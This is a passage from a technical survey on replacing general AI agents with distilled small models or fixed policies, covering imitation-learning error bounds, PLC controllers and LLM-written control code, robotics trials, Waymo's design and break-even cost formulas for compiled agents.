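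Distillation can also produce a policy that covers more tasks than any of its teachers. Rusu and colleagues trained one larger network on all ten teachers, with a separate output layer for each game, and it reached 89.3% of their scores. Engineers have since used the method for small controllers in mobile networks, as in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025).

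### Why small errors grow

An agent is harder to copy than a classifier because its actions affect what it sees next. Suppose a student model trained on a teacher's invoice traces opens the wrong supplier's record. The teacher never made this mistake, so no trace shows how to recover from it. The student is now in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on the damage. Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher at a rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that the *teacher* meets. Then

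$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square arises because the student has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with probability about $\epsilon$, and after that mistake up to $T$ further steps can go wrong. On a task of 50 steps with an error rate of 1%, the student can average as many as 25 extra mistakes, or half of all the steps. If errors didn't spread, the average would be 0.5. Growth with the square of $T$ is the worst case, though some problems reach it.

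Now suppose the error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations that the *student* meets. The bound becomes

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right afterwards. Opening the wrong record costs a step or two, so $u$ is small, and with $u=2$ the extra cost in the example is at most 1. But if a single action can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and then this bound is no better than the first. Paying the wrong supplier might be such an action. So even a student with plenty of practice needs separate protection against irreversible errors.

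### Training the student on its own runs

The second bound suggests a remedy, which Ross and colleagues called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The student does the task, and the teacher states what it would have done in each situation the student reached. The student then trains on these answers together with all the earlier examples, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the examples include the student's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

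*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for each token in that answer, and the student adjusts towards them. The method is "on-policy" because the examples come from the student's current policy. With a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million, it improved the students about twice as much as older distillation methods did on summaries, translation and arithmetic. It requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't work with a teacher that returns only text.

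On-policy training also lets the owner reverse the divergence and minimize $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, which penalizes the student for doing things the teacher would rarely do. The student then keeps to the teacher's most likely actions, so its behavior is less varied. The ordinary form instead penalizes the student for neglecting anything the teacher might do, which can spread a small model's probability over poor choices. Agarwal and colleagues found that which form works better depends on the task.

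In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy distillation has an added problem when the student is an agent, because a weak student soon reaches situations that are unfamiliar to the teacher too. The teacher's uncertainty about the student's output rose with every turn, and longer training hardly reduced it. They therefore had the teacher take all the turns at the start of training, then gradually fewer, and none in the last fifth. This raised average success rates by a relative 20% to 33% over plain on-policy distillation, and the smallest student gained most. When the teacher kept a constant share of the turns, students earned more partial credit but completed fewer tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that these students never learned to recover without help.

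Reinforcement learning can make a student model better than its teacher by rewarding it for finishing the task. But *ATOD* (2026) explains that a small student rarely finishes a task at first, so it gets few rewards to learn from. The paper combines reinforcement learning with distillation.

### How close students come to their teachers

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, had a teacher model with 32 billion parameters answer questions by searching Wikipedia and writing short programs. They kept one successful trace for each of 1,000 factual and 2,000 mathematical questions, and trained student models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these traces. The students learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and actions but not the search results, which come from the tool. A small model can store fewer facts than a large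 one, so learning how to look up answers should help it more than memorizing them.

Small students often wrote code that didn't run, so Kang and colleagues had the student propose eight actions at each step, discarded those that failed, and chose the one whose result was most common. This raised the 3B student's mathematics score from 54.4% to 60.2%, but it reduced the saving from using a smaller model because the student had to write eight actions per step instead of one.

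The newest of these experiments is *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, October 2026). A harness is the software around an agent's model. Here it lists the available actions, tracks where the agent has been and warns the agent when it goes in circles. Choi and colleagues ask the teacher for its next action twice, once with the harness's information and once without. When the two actions differ, they train the student to prefer the one chosen with the information. For example, a teacher shopping for a blue shirt in size M might buy the first blue shirt it finds, but select the size first if the harness reports that no size has been chosen.

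The table gives success rates on kinds of tasks the students had trained on. WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments) are text simulations, like ALFWorld, the household tasks described earlier.

| Experiment | Task | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Factual questions | 32B: 56.4% | 3B: 38.6% | 49.4% |
| Kang and colleagues | Mathematics | 32B: 69.2% | 3B: 30.5% | 60.2% |
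| Li and colleagues | ALFWorld | 30B: 43.6% | 4B: 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Li and colleagues | WebShop | 30B: 19.3% | 4B: 8.3% | 17.8% |
| Choi and colleagues | ALFWorld | 8B: 50.0% | 1.7B: 20.7% | 51.4% |
| Choi and colleagues | WebShop | 30B: 18.8% | 0.6B: 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Choi and colleagues | ScienceWorld | 30B: 20.1% | 0.6B: 3.4% | 9.4% |

Training closed most of the gap in six of the seven rows, but these teachers are weak. In Guo and colleagues' tests of skill libraries, GPT-4o solved 96.3% of its ALFWorld tasks without a library. The set-ups differ, but a student that matches a teacher with a 50% success rate is still far from able to replace a strong agent. A company replacing a frontier model (one of the most capable available) would start with a much better teacher, and these experiments don't show how much of that teacher's ability a small student would keep.

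Students can learn a task without learning much about how to recover from their own mistakes. On ALFWorld, untrained students escaped from 46.8% of the dead ends they got into. Ordinary on-policy methods more than doubled the number of tasks solved on some tests, but none clearly improved this escape rate. Choi and colleagues' method raised it to 59.7%.

### NVIDIA's argument for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a June 2025 paper by NVIDIA researchers, counts most models under 10B parameters as small. As evidence of their ability, it cites Microsoft's Phi-3 small, a 7B model that matched models of up to 70B from the same generation in language understanding, and an 8B Salesforce model that beat GPT-4o at calling tools. The saving of 10 to 30 times mentioned earlier is in time, energy and computation, for a 7B model compared with one of 70B to 175B. Fine-tuning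 a 7B model takes only a few GPU-hours.

The other premises are about agents. An agent leaves most of a large model's skills unused. The software that reads the model's output needs one exact format, which a small model can learn to produce every time. An agent can call a different model at each step, so its owner can replace the models one at a time. Each call also produces a possible training example.

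The researchers turn this last premise into a procedure:

1. Log the agent's model calls, apart from conversation with users.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal and confidential data.
3. Group the calls automatically to find recurring tasks.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
5. Fine-tune it on that task's examples, using distillation where it helps.
6. Retrain the small models, and the router that sends requests to them, as usage changes.

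An office that handles a thousand invoices a month would need ten months to log 10,000 examples of a step that occurs once per invoice, and more than eight years to log 100,000. The compilers described earlier needed about three traces. This kind of distillation therefore mainly suits high-volume businesses, unless fewer examples are enough.

General agents may be replaced by smaller fine-tuned models once tasks stabilize. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) reports that a 27B model fine-tuned on only 100 examples did better on 35 new healthcare administration tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 25.7% of them without that training. But the test was small, and 27B is well above NVIDIA's limit for a small model.

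*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) comes closest to testing the whole procedure. The developers first settled the behaviour by rewriting prompts for a frontier model, then trained an 8B model on 11,600 examples from more than 500 batches of real work. The smaller model reached 0.913 agreement on held-out cases. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of a disagreement. They settled the behaviour first because retraining for each change would have taken days or weeks, while changing a prompt takes minutes. NVIDIA's figure of a few GPU-hours covers only the training run.

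The NVIDIA researchers also estimated what share of model calls small models could take over in three open-source agents. The estimates were 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates ordinary programs through their on-screen interfaces. The researchers based these figures on what each agent uses its model for, without training any replacements. Even if the estimates are right, large models would still handle between 30% and 60% of the calls.

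### The objections and the later evidence

The NVIDIA researchers most often face the objection that a large model will understand any task better than a small one of the same generation. They reply that an owner can fine-tune the small model or let it reason for longer, and that agents break problems into pieces too simple to need broad understanding.

The evidence partly supports fine-tuning small models. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can work out which functions in a program call which others. After training on 8,454 programs, a 1.5B model scored 65.1, ahead of GPT-5.4 (60.0) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (64.5), neither of which had this training, but behind Claude Opus 4.6 (72.9). A 32B model with the same training scored 71.2, so size still helped. Training mostly removed bookkeeping errors and didn't supply the ability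 to reason about what code does. A small fine-tuned model probably won't match the best general model, but this matters less than it seems to because an owner only needs a model that is good enough for the job.

Breaking up tasks also helps. In *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026) had six models write workflows for IT departments at IBM. When the software prompted for a workflow piece by piece, the smaller model Mistral Small produced a correctly structured one 95.7% of the time, at about one cent per workflow. This figure covers only structure, so a workflow counted as correct could still do the wrong thing.

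The reply is weaker for hard tasks. In *Delegent* (2026), a frontier model handles software-engineering tasks and gives the easy parts to a small model. This cut the frontier model's cost to a third without reducing the number of tasks solved. But the small model did much worse when it worked alone, and the frontier model had to read everything the small model produced. NVIDIA's researchers wanted the reverse arrangement, with small models as the default and large ones as the exception. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* shares NVIDIA's view, but it also leaves some work to large models, including complex code repair, questions that need a lot of knowledge, and safety-critical judgement in unfamiliar conditions.

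The second objection is that hosting costs can cancel out a small model's savings. A specialist for one company's invoices is idle most of the day, unlike a general model that many customers share. If the specialist is 20 times cheaper at full load but its hardware is busy only a twentieth as much of the time as the general model's, it costs just as much per task. The company also has to pay people to run it. NVIDIA's researchers answer that scheduling software is improving and set-up costs are falling.

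The question is still open for specialist models, but much less so for small general models, which a provider can share among customers like large ones. *Delegent* found that even at ordinary market prices for a 27B model, the total cost of a task fell to 38% of what it had been. Fine-tuning with adapters may also help specialist models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged, so in principle one server can hold a single base model and many adapters.

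Finally, the industry has a head start with large models. It has invested heavily in central hosting, judges small models by tests of general ability, and gives them little publicity. The NVIDIA researchers accept that this could keep large models dominant, but they expect the advantages of small models to outweigh it. In early 2026, *EffGen* (2026) still described the main agent frameworks as built for large models, so that users of small models had to adapt prompts and handle failures by hand.

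That head start can look like a difference in ability. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that a frontier model reached 97.3% accuracy on business tasks at 22 cents per query, while a much smaller model in the same harness reached 75.0%. After automatic changes to the harness, a small model did about as well as the large one at 8% of the cost, without distillation. So part of the gap came from software designed around another model, and that part should shrink as tools improve. The need to retrain a specialist whenever its job changes does not come from inertia, and better tools will only partly remove it.

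### Small is not the same as narrow

Much of this evidence is about models that are small but still broad. The small models in *Delegent* and the IBM trial are general models that anyone can give other work. Kang and colleagues trained their student models on two kinds of question, but the models still choose their own searches and write their own code. In *String* (2026), developers trained models on traces from a system with many apps, and the tests included apps that were not in the traces. Training made a 4B model a more efficient general user of that system. It used 65% fewer tokens because it no longer had to explore the interface, and it solved 14 of 20 tasks instead of 12, though that improvement could be chance.

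*Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) compared models under 10B parameters working alone, as single agents with tools, and in teams. Single agents gave the best balance of cost and performance, while teams cost more for little gain. A small model may therefore be most practical as a cheaper general agent, which an owner would not consider a narrow policy.

*How Small Can You Go?* (2026), by contrast, describes models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters that were trained for a single task, extracting the merchant's name from a bank transaction. The company deployed the best of them on its servers. Such a model is a fixed policy in the full sense, since it does one job and has no steps to plan.

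*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) goes further and trains a whole travel-booking procedure into a 3B model. The trained model gets almost no instructions because the order of steps is in its weights. It did better than the same 3B model directed through the steps by outside software, significantly so on four of five criteria, including task success. Its information was as accurate as that of a frontier model with the procedure in its prompt, but it scored only about 82% as high on natural conversation and handling awkward cases.

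That shortfall affects customers who change their minds halfway through a booking or ask for something the procedure doesn't cover. The travel company could send them to a general agent or to a person, but the 3B model would first have to detect cases it can't handle, and training on successful bookings gives it few examples of those.

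## Fixed controllers in factories, vehicles and office software

For decades, most factory machines have run on fixed policies that respond only to situations an engineer foresaw. Engineers therefore design the rest of the plant to keep unforeseen situations rare and, where possible, harmless.

### How a programmable logic controller works

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and operates devices such as motors and valves. It repeats a cycle called a scan, in which it reads all its inputs, runs its program once and writes all its outputs. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) simulated controllers that make ten scans a second.

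A controller for a pump that fills a tank might start the pump when the level falls below 20%, stop it when the level rises above 80%, and otherwise leave it as it is. At 50%, the right output depends on whether the level was last below 20% or above 80%, so the controller has to store a value from earlier scans. Real programs store many such values, including timers and counters, but the same starting values and the same sequence of inputs always lead to the same outputs.

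Each scan also has a time limit. If the program overruns it, a watchdog timer typically halts the program and the outputs go to a preset safe state. Engineers can guarantee that the program will meet the limit because it does a bounded amount of work per scan. There is no such guarantee for a general agent. García-Carrasco and colleagues timed one on a simple phone task, and it typically took as long as several hundred scans.

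Factory engineers decide in advance how machines should respond to faults. An engineer can spend a week working out what a press should do when a part jams, test the answer in simulation and ask a colleague to check it. The running press has only a fraction of a second to respond, and a mistake can cause permanent injury. The engineer's answer is often an interlock, which blocks an action until certain conditions hold. For example, the press cannot close while the safety gate is open. An interlock is a guard, and its fallback is usually to stop the machine and wait for a person.

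This costs money because a stopped line earns nothing until somebody arrives. People may no longer understand the fixed logic either. Chang and Khan point out that control logic is often decades old and that many plants have lost the source code, although their controllers still run.

### Language models that write controller code

Language models have started to do some of the work of designing controllers, but the controllers stay fixed. *Spec2Control* (2025) describes a system that reads written descriptions of how a plant should behave and assembles control logic from a library of ready-made blocks. The logic was more than 97% correct against a baseline, and the system reduced engineering effort by about 95%. It did not yet handle sequences, in which one operation has to finish before the next begins.

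Tests that run the finished programs give lower scores. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 301 tasks in Structured Text, a standard PLC language, and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Across all the models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. When the models wrote the code directly, success fell from 87% on tasks with reference programs of up to 20 lines to 49% on those with more than 80.

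One of the faulty programs was for a shift register, which moves each of four bits one place along. The program wrote the new bit into the first place before moving the old one out, so the new value spread to all four places. A reset two scans later hid the error. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 behavioral failures that Chen and colleagues examined. Such failures matter in a factory because a motor responds to the outputs of every scan.

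A program that matches a reference program can still run a machine badly. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected model-written programs to simulated plants whose sensor readings depend on the program's previous actions. One program signaled a gripper to close, waited a fixed time and then raised the lift. When the gripper closed slowly, but still within its specified range, the lift rose without the workpiece.

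GPT-5.5 wrote each program in one attempt without feedback. It completed 84% of the cases that involved a single function and the same share when several functions served one job, but only 25% when independent jobs shared equipment. In those cases, it also broke a safety rule in 65% of the motion-control runs and 32% of the material-handling runs.

Four methods that added checks and repairs did not consistently improve the results. In one case, the program waited for the receiving device to confirm that it had the workpiece before letting go, but the device could confirm this only after the release. The model had written the formal checks from the same misunderstanding, so the program passed them and then waited forever. Kim and colleagues haven't compared their simulated plants with real equipment, and they say any physical use needs independent engineering review. The scores are for models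 available by September 2026 and will date quickly. The flawed checks are a more lasting problem, because a stronger model that writes both the program and its tests can still misread the same sentence both times.

Chang and Khan tested whether Claude could reconstruct a controller's program from recordings of its inputs and outputs. This would help owners who have lost the source code but still have years of logs. They gave Claude a summary of 4,000 scans and allowed it up to three checks against the recording. The final program reproduced the recording exactly in 43 of 47 cases. On average, the programs matched the originals in 94% of scans on new random inputs and 83% on inputs designed to trigger rare behavior. The program for one pulse generator had seemed correct but matched in only 13% of scans.

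Most of the errors were in branches that never ran during the recording. For 31 of the imperfect programs, Chang and Khan supplied a second recording that covered those branches, and agreement on further unseen inputs rose from 80% to 98%. The alarm program compiled from one trace failed for much the same reason. More traces are easy to produce for a phone app, but the rare branches of a plant's controller often handle faults, and an owner may not want to cause a fault to record it.

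The experiment also shows why a table of a controller's past behavior isn't enough to copy it. An older method, which builds a state machine from the recording, matched the controller in 97% of recorded scans but only 40% of scans with new inputs. The state machine can't represent elapsed time directly, so it needs 30 separate states for a three-second timer, whereas Claude writes a single timer.

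### An optimizer turned into a table

Engineers can sometimes derive a complete table from an optimizer called *model predictive control*, without recordings or guesswork. At each time step, the controller measures the plant's state and uses a model to predict the effects of possible action sequences. It selects the lowest-cost sequence within the equipment's limits, carries out only the first action, and repeats the calculation at the next step with fresh measurements. In Millidge's terms, this is direct optimization, though only over actions within one job.

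Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos (2002), in *The Explicit Linear Quadratic Regulator for Constrained Systems*, showed how to do the calculation in advance for all states at once. The model has to be linear, the cost quadratic and the limits linear. The states then divide into regions with flat boundaries, and in region $i$ the best action is

$$u = F_i x + g_i$$

where $F_i$ and $g_i$ are fixed numbers. The controller stores the regions and their formulas. To act, it finds the region that contains the current state and applies the formula, with no optimization at run time.

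An example with one variable is small enough to solve by hand. Let $x$ be a cart's distance from its mark in meters, and let $u$ be the distance a motor moves it in the next second, so the next state is $x+u$. The motor can move the cart at most one meter either way. The cost is

$$(x+u)^2 + u^2$$

which penalizes both the distance that remains and the effort. Setting the derivative $2(x+u)+2u$ to zero gives $u=-x/2$. The motor can do this as long as $x$ lies between −2 and 2. Beyond that it should do as much as it can, so the whole table is

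$$u(x)=\begin{cases}1 & x<-2\\ -x/2 & -2\le x\le 2\\ -1 & x>2\end{cases}$$

This table gives exactly the optimizer's answer for every $x$, whereas a distilled student only approximates its teacher. The table remains correct as long as the model, the objective and the limits remain correct.

If the motor wears out and can move the cart only half a meter, the correct rule becomes $u=-x/2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, $u=-0.5$ above 1, and $u=0.5$ below −1.

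| Distance $x$ | Stored action | Correct action with the worn motor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1.6 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 |

For every distance above one meter, the table now lists a larger move than the motor can make. This does little harm in this example, because the motor stops at half a meter, which happens to be the best action. With a second motor, the table's error matters more. Suppose two motors move the same cart by $u$ and $v$, and the cost is $(x+u+v)^2+u^2+v^2$. While each can move it a full meter, the best plan at $x=2.4$ is −0.8 for both. If the first motor weakens to 0.5, the second should move −0.95 to compensate, but the stored table still gives it −0.8.

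An online optimizer would find −0.95 if a sensor or a person had updated the limit in its model. Engineers could also have made the limit an extra input to the table. In the one-motor case, a limit of $L$ gives $u=-x/2$ up to a distance of $2L$ and $\pm L$ beyond it. A stored policy can cover any change that someone anticipated in this way, but each extra input makes the table larger.

Tables grow quickly with the number of motors and steps. Each region of a table corresponds to one combination of limits that the best plan reaches. At each step, a motor is at its upper limit, at its lower limit, or in between, so a plan of $N$ steps for one motor has up to $3^N$ combinations. That is 59,049 for ten steps and about 3.5 billion for twenty steps, or for two motors over ten steps. Most combinations never occur in a best plan, so real tables are far smaller, but they still become impractical for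 large systems. Precomputation therefore suits small, fast devices with stable limits. A refinery has many interacting variables, changing prices and minutes between decisions, so it makes more sense to keep the optimizer running there.

### Dedicated and flexible automation

Factory planners face a similar choice when they buy machines. A dedicated machine makes one product, or a few close variants, very fast. A flexible one, such as a robot arm with interchangeable tools, usually makes each unit more slowly but can switch products quickly.

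Suppose a dedicated machine makes 1,000 parts an hour and takes eight hours to set up for a different part, while a flexible one makes 600 an hour and needs ten minutes. For a batch of $n$ parts, the two take equally long when

$$\frac{n}{1000}+8=\frac{n}{600}+\frac{1}{6}$$

which gives $n=11{,}750$. The dedicated machine is faster for larger batches and the flexible one for smaller ones. A plant that makes a million identical parts a year hardly needs flexibility. If the same million consists of 500 variants in batches of 2,000, the dedicated machine would spend most of its time being set up. The planner also has to guess how long the product will sell, because a dedicated machine may be worth little once the product is gone.

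Tesla's Model 3 is a well-documented case of automating too early, because Tesla installed a highly automated line while it was still working out how to build the car in volume. In April 2018 Elon Musk, its chief executive, told CBS News that a complex network of conveyor belts had not worked and that Tesla had removed it. He also wrote that "excessive automation" had been a mistake. A few weeks later he told investors about robots that were meant to place fiberglass mats on battery packs but often failed to pick them up. Tesla eventually tested cars without the mats, found no difference in noise and dropped the part, so better robots would have automated an unnecessary step. The volume was high enough to justify dedicated equipment, but the process had not yet stabilized.

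### Software that replays clicks

Offices use a form of dedicated automation called *robotic process automation* (RPA), which is software that operates other programs through their screens. Somebody records the clicks and keystrokes for a task, or lists them by hand, and the software replays them with new values. For the invoices, it would open the accounting program, type the supplier's number into one box and the amount into another, and press the save button. This is useful when the accounting program is old and other software can't connect to it directly.

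An RPA script has to find each box and button on every run by its label, internal name or position on the screen. If an update moves a button, the script may stop or click on whatever is there now. A factory owner decides when to alter a machine that a PLC controls, but an office that uses RPA often depends on screens that another company can redesign without warning.

The best independent evidence on breakage comes from software testing, where developers replay recorded clicks to check that a website still works. Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella (2016), in *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, examined 453 versions of popular web applications and found 1,065 breakages. Nearly three quarters occurred because the script could no longer find an element on the page. Office scripts break in the same way, but may do so less often, because an accounting program probably changes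 less often than a web application under active development.

Most figures on office RPA come from companies with a commercial interest in it. Pegasystems, which sells automation software, reported in 2019 that 87% of the managers it surveyed had experienced some failures of their software robots, and that 41% found upkeep more demanding than expected. The consulting firm EY wrote in 2016 that it had seen 30% to 50% of first RPA projects fail. Neither figure measures how often a working script breaks or how many hours a repair takes. An owner would need both to compare a script with an agent, but independent measurements of them are scarce.

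### A general robot on a production line

In the examples so far, a person or a model sets the policy in advance and a simple device carries it out. In recent robots, a large general model also controls the movements. Google DeepMind announced one such model on November 10, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that takes camera images and natural-language instructions and produces movements.

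The announcement included a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Apptronik humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in designated containers. 宋 (2026) adds in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the brackets had to be in the order the production line needed them. The Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

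The trial was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration or the pace. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reports a comparable trial in which a wheeled robot moved 60 containers an hour for over eight hours and succeeded more than 90% of the time. At that pace, a 96% success rate would mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift. That could be acceptable if the robot detects and picks up a dropped bracket, but much less so if the wrong bracket reaches the line.

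The owner fixed the job in advance, and probably the model's weights too. Apptronik's chief executive, quoted by 宋, said that a few weeks of further training had markedly improved performance and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line, so the robots were apparently trained for this job before they started work. The individual movements were not fixed, because loose brackets lie differently every time and the model has to work out each grasp from camera images. The workflow may not have been entirely fixed either. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model in the same family that decides when to switch between tasks, checks whether they succeeded and suggests corrections.

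The underlying model remains broad. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, with uneven results. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93% at closing a toolbox, 75% at taking a hanging mug down to a table and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The higher rate at Mercedes may be partly due to the weeks of specialized training, though sorting brackets could also be easier than sweeping. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* says the previous version can adapt to any two-armed robot within hours, whereas most robots learn one task and repeat it. A Google DeepMind (2025) announcement had already described tasks that one kind of robot learned and other kinds could then perform.

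Mercedes is using this breadth for narrow work. In WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul*, its production chief says the right tasks for such robots are repetitive and hazardous. If the same few brackets arrived in the same order for years, a dedicated sorting machine would very likely be faster and more reliable. A general model is more useful where the mix of parts keeps changing, work that factories have often left to people. In that case the robot would provide the flexibility that a person did, and the fixed machines around it would stay.

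### What Waymo fixes before the car drives

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has moved from narrow components to broader ones. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes early self-driving systems that had separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. These modules became impossible to maintain as systems grew, and Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant.

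Those models are too large to run in a car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company adapts one foundation model into large teacher models for driving, simulating traffic and critiquing the driving. It then distills each teacher into a smaller student, and the driving student runs in the car. NVIDIA's researchers recommend the same sequence for office agents, but driving is a much broader task than office work such as reading invoices.

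Waymo's driving system combines fast and slow parts. The fast part merges data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The slow part is a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that provides hints about unusual scenes. For instance, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is physically clear, a hint can lead the car to turn around. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow and too poor at judging space to control a car directly.

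In Waymo's cars, a separate validation layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical constraints and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. It serves as an interlock, but Waymo describes it as an AI system in its own right, so it is much more complex than a safety-gate rule. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, defended this design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo has an interest in this argument because some of its competitors rely on a single model from sensors to steering.

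The cars do not appear to learn while they drive. The critic flags poor driving in the logs, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, then tests the retrained system in simulation before releasing it. Between releases, the student's weights, the job and the validation layer presumably stay fixed, though the car keeps replanning its path. Waymo's driver is narrow in that it only drives, but it handles a wider range of situations than the collection of specialized modules it replaced. Waymo also still uses the large teachers to train each new version.

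## When replacing the agent saves money

Replacing an agent with a fixed policy saves money only if the task recurs often enough to repay the cost of building the policy. The number of runs needed can be two or a quarter of a million, and it depends heavily on whether a person has to check the result.

### The break-even count

Let $C$ be the cost of building the fixed policy, $a$ the agent's cost per run and $r$ the fixed policy's cost per run. After $n$ runs the agent has cost $na$ and the fixed policy $C+nr$. The two are equal at the break-even count

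$$N=\frac{C}{a-r}$$

The prices for the artist program that García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled, with the traces included in the building cost, give (in dollars)

$$N=\frac{0.110}{0.002247-0.000023}\approx 49.5$$

so the program has repaid its cost by the 50th run. Making the program itself cheaper would hardly help. At a tenth of its running cost, the break-even count would still be 49. When the running cost is this small, the count is simply the number of agent runs that the building money would have bought.

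Replacing an agent pays off sooner when it works through a screen, because reading a new screenshot at every step is expensive. In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) compiled programs for seven on-screen tasks, including adding a contact and filling in a small spreadsheet. The programs that worked repaid the cost of compiling after 1.4 to 15.5 uses, or 4.4 to 18.7 if the owner also had to pay for the traces.

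Fifty runs is a small number for a company, but one person may not repeat a task that often on their phone. Each of the three AppWorld tasks had only 24 to 27 cases, so an owner who ran every case once would not have recovered the cost of any of the three programs.

The agent's price in the formula should be its price per completed task, since failed runs cost money too. If a run succeeds with probability $s$ and the owner repeats failed runs, a completed task costs $a/s$ on average. In a test by Ming and colleagues, one agent completed 14 of 30 calendar entries and used the equivalent of about 535,000 input tokens per run, or 1.15 million per completed entry. The compiled program completed all 30 with about 640 tokens each.

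Fixing only the order of the steps can save money. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) compares letting a model choose the next step with letting code choose it, using the same models, prompts and tools to translate old business programs. In the category with the largest gap, a successful translation cost more than $140 when a model chose the steps and about $40 when code did.

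These figures don't include the value of time. The artist program takes half a second and the agent takes 46. If someone earning $60 an hour is waiting for the result, the program saves about 76 cents of that person's time per run, over 300 times what it saves in model fees. For a job that runs overnight, the speed is worth almost nothing.

### Failed builds, handed-back runs and changes

The simple formula assumes that building works the first time. In the trials of Ming and colleagues, 9 of 20 attempts failed, and the owner pays for those as well. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a failed one costs $C_{\text{fail}}$, the expected cost of getting a working program is

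$$C+\left(\frac1p-1\right)C_{\text{fail}}$$

If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the artist program's break-even count doubles to about 99. A failure can cost much more than a success, because the compiler keeps calling the model for repairs when it runs into trouble. With DeepSeek, one of the three models, the median failed attempt cost 6.6 times as much as the median successful one. However, the failures were on different tasks, which may have been harder.

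The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, which is doubtful. Ming and colleagues compiled 11 combinations of task and model three times each. Five succeeded every time and four failed every time, so an owner can learn little about a particular task from an average success rate.

Failed attempts can add a lot to the cost of compiling robot skills. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), successful attempts cost $5.46 to $7.99 per skill. But the whole program of 20 attempts cost $384 and produced seven finished skills, or $55 per skill and $96 per compiled task. In a second experiment, three attempts that failed to compile cost another $278.

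Even a working program won't handle every case forever. Suppose it hands a share $f$ of runs back to the agent, after already spending $r$ on them. Suppose also that each run has a chance $h$ of meeting a change in the task, such as a new invoice layout, and that each change costs $D$ to put right. An average run now costs $r+fa+hD$. The saving per run is $a$ minus that sum, so

$$N=\frac{C}{(1-f)a-r-hD}$$

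The table applies this to the artist program, on the assumption that every change means building the program again from scratch ($D=C$).

| Share of runs handed back | Average runs between changes | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no changes | 50 |
| 10% | no changes | 55 |
| 50% | no changes | 100 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 52 |
| 0 | 100 | 98 |
| 0 | 60 | 282 |
| 10% | 100 | 122 |
| 0 | 49 or fewer | never pays |

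Handing runs back does little harm, because the program spends so little on the cases it can't finish. It could hand back 98% of runs and still pay for itself after about 5,000 runs. Frequent changes do more harm. If they come more often than about every 49 runs, a typical program breaks before it has earned back its cost, and more runs won't help. Ming and colleagues derive the same condition for programs that the owner rebuilds after each change.

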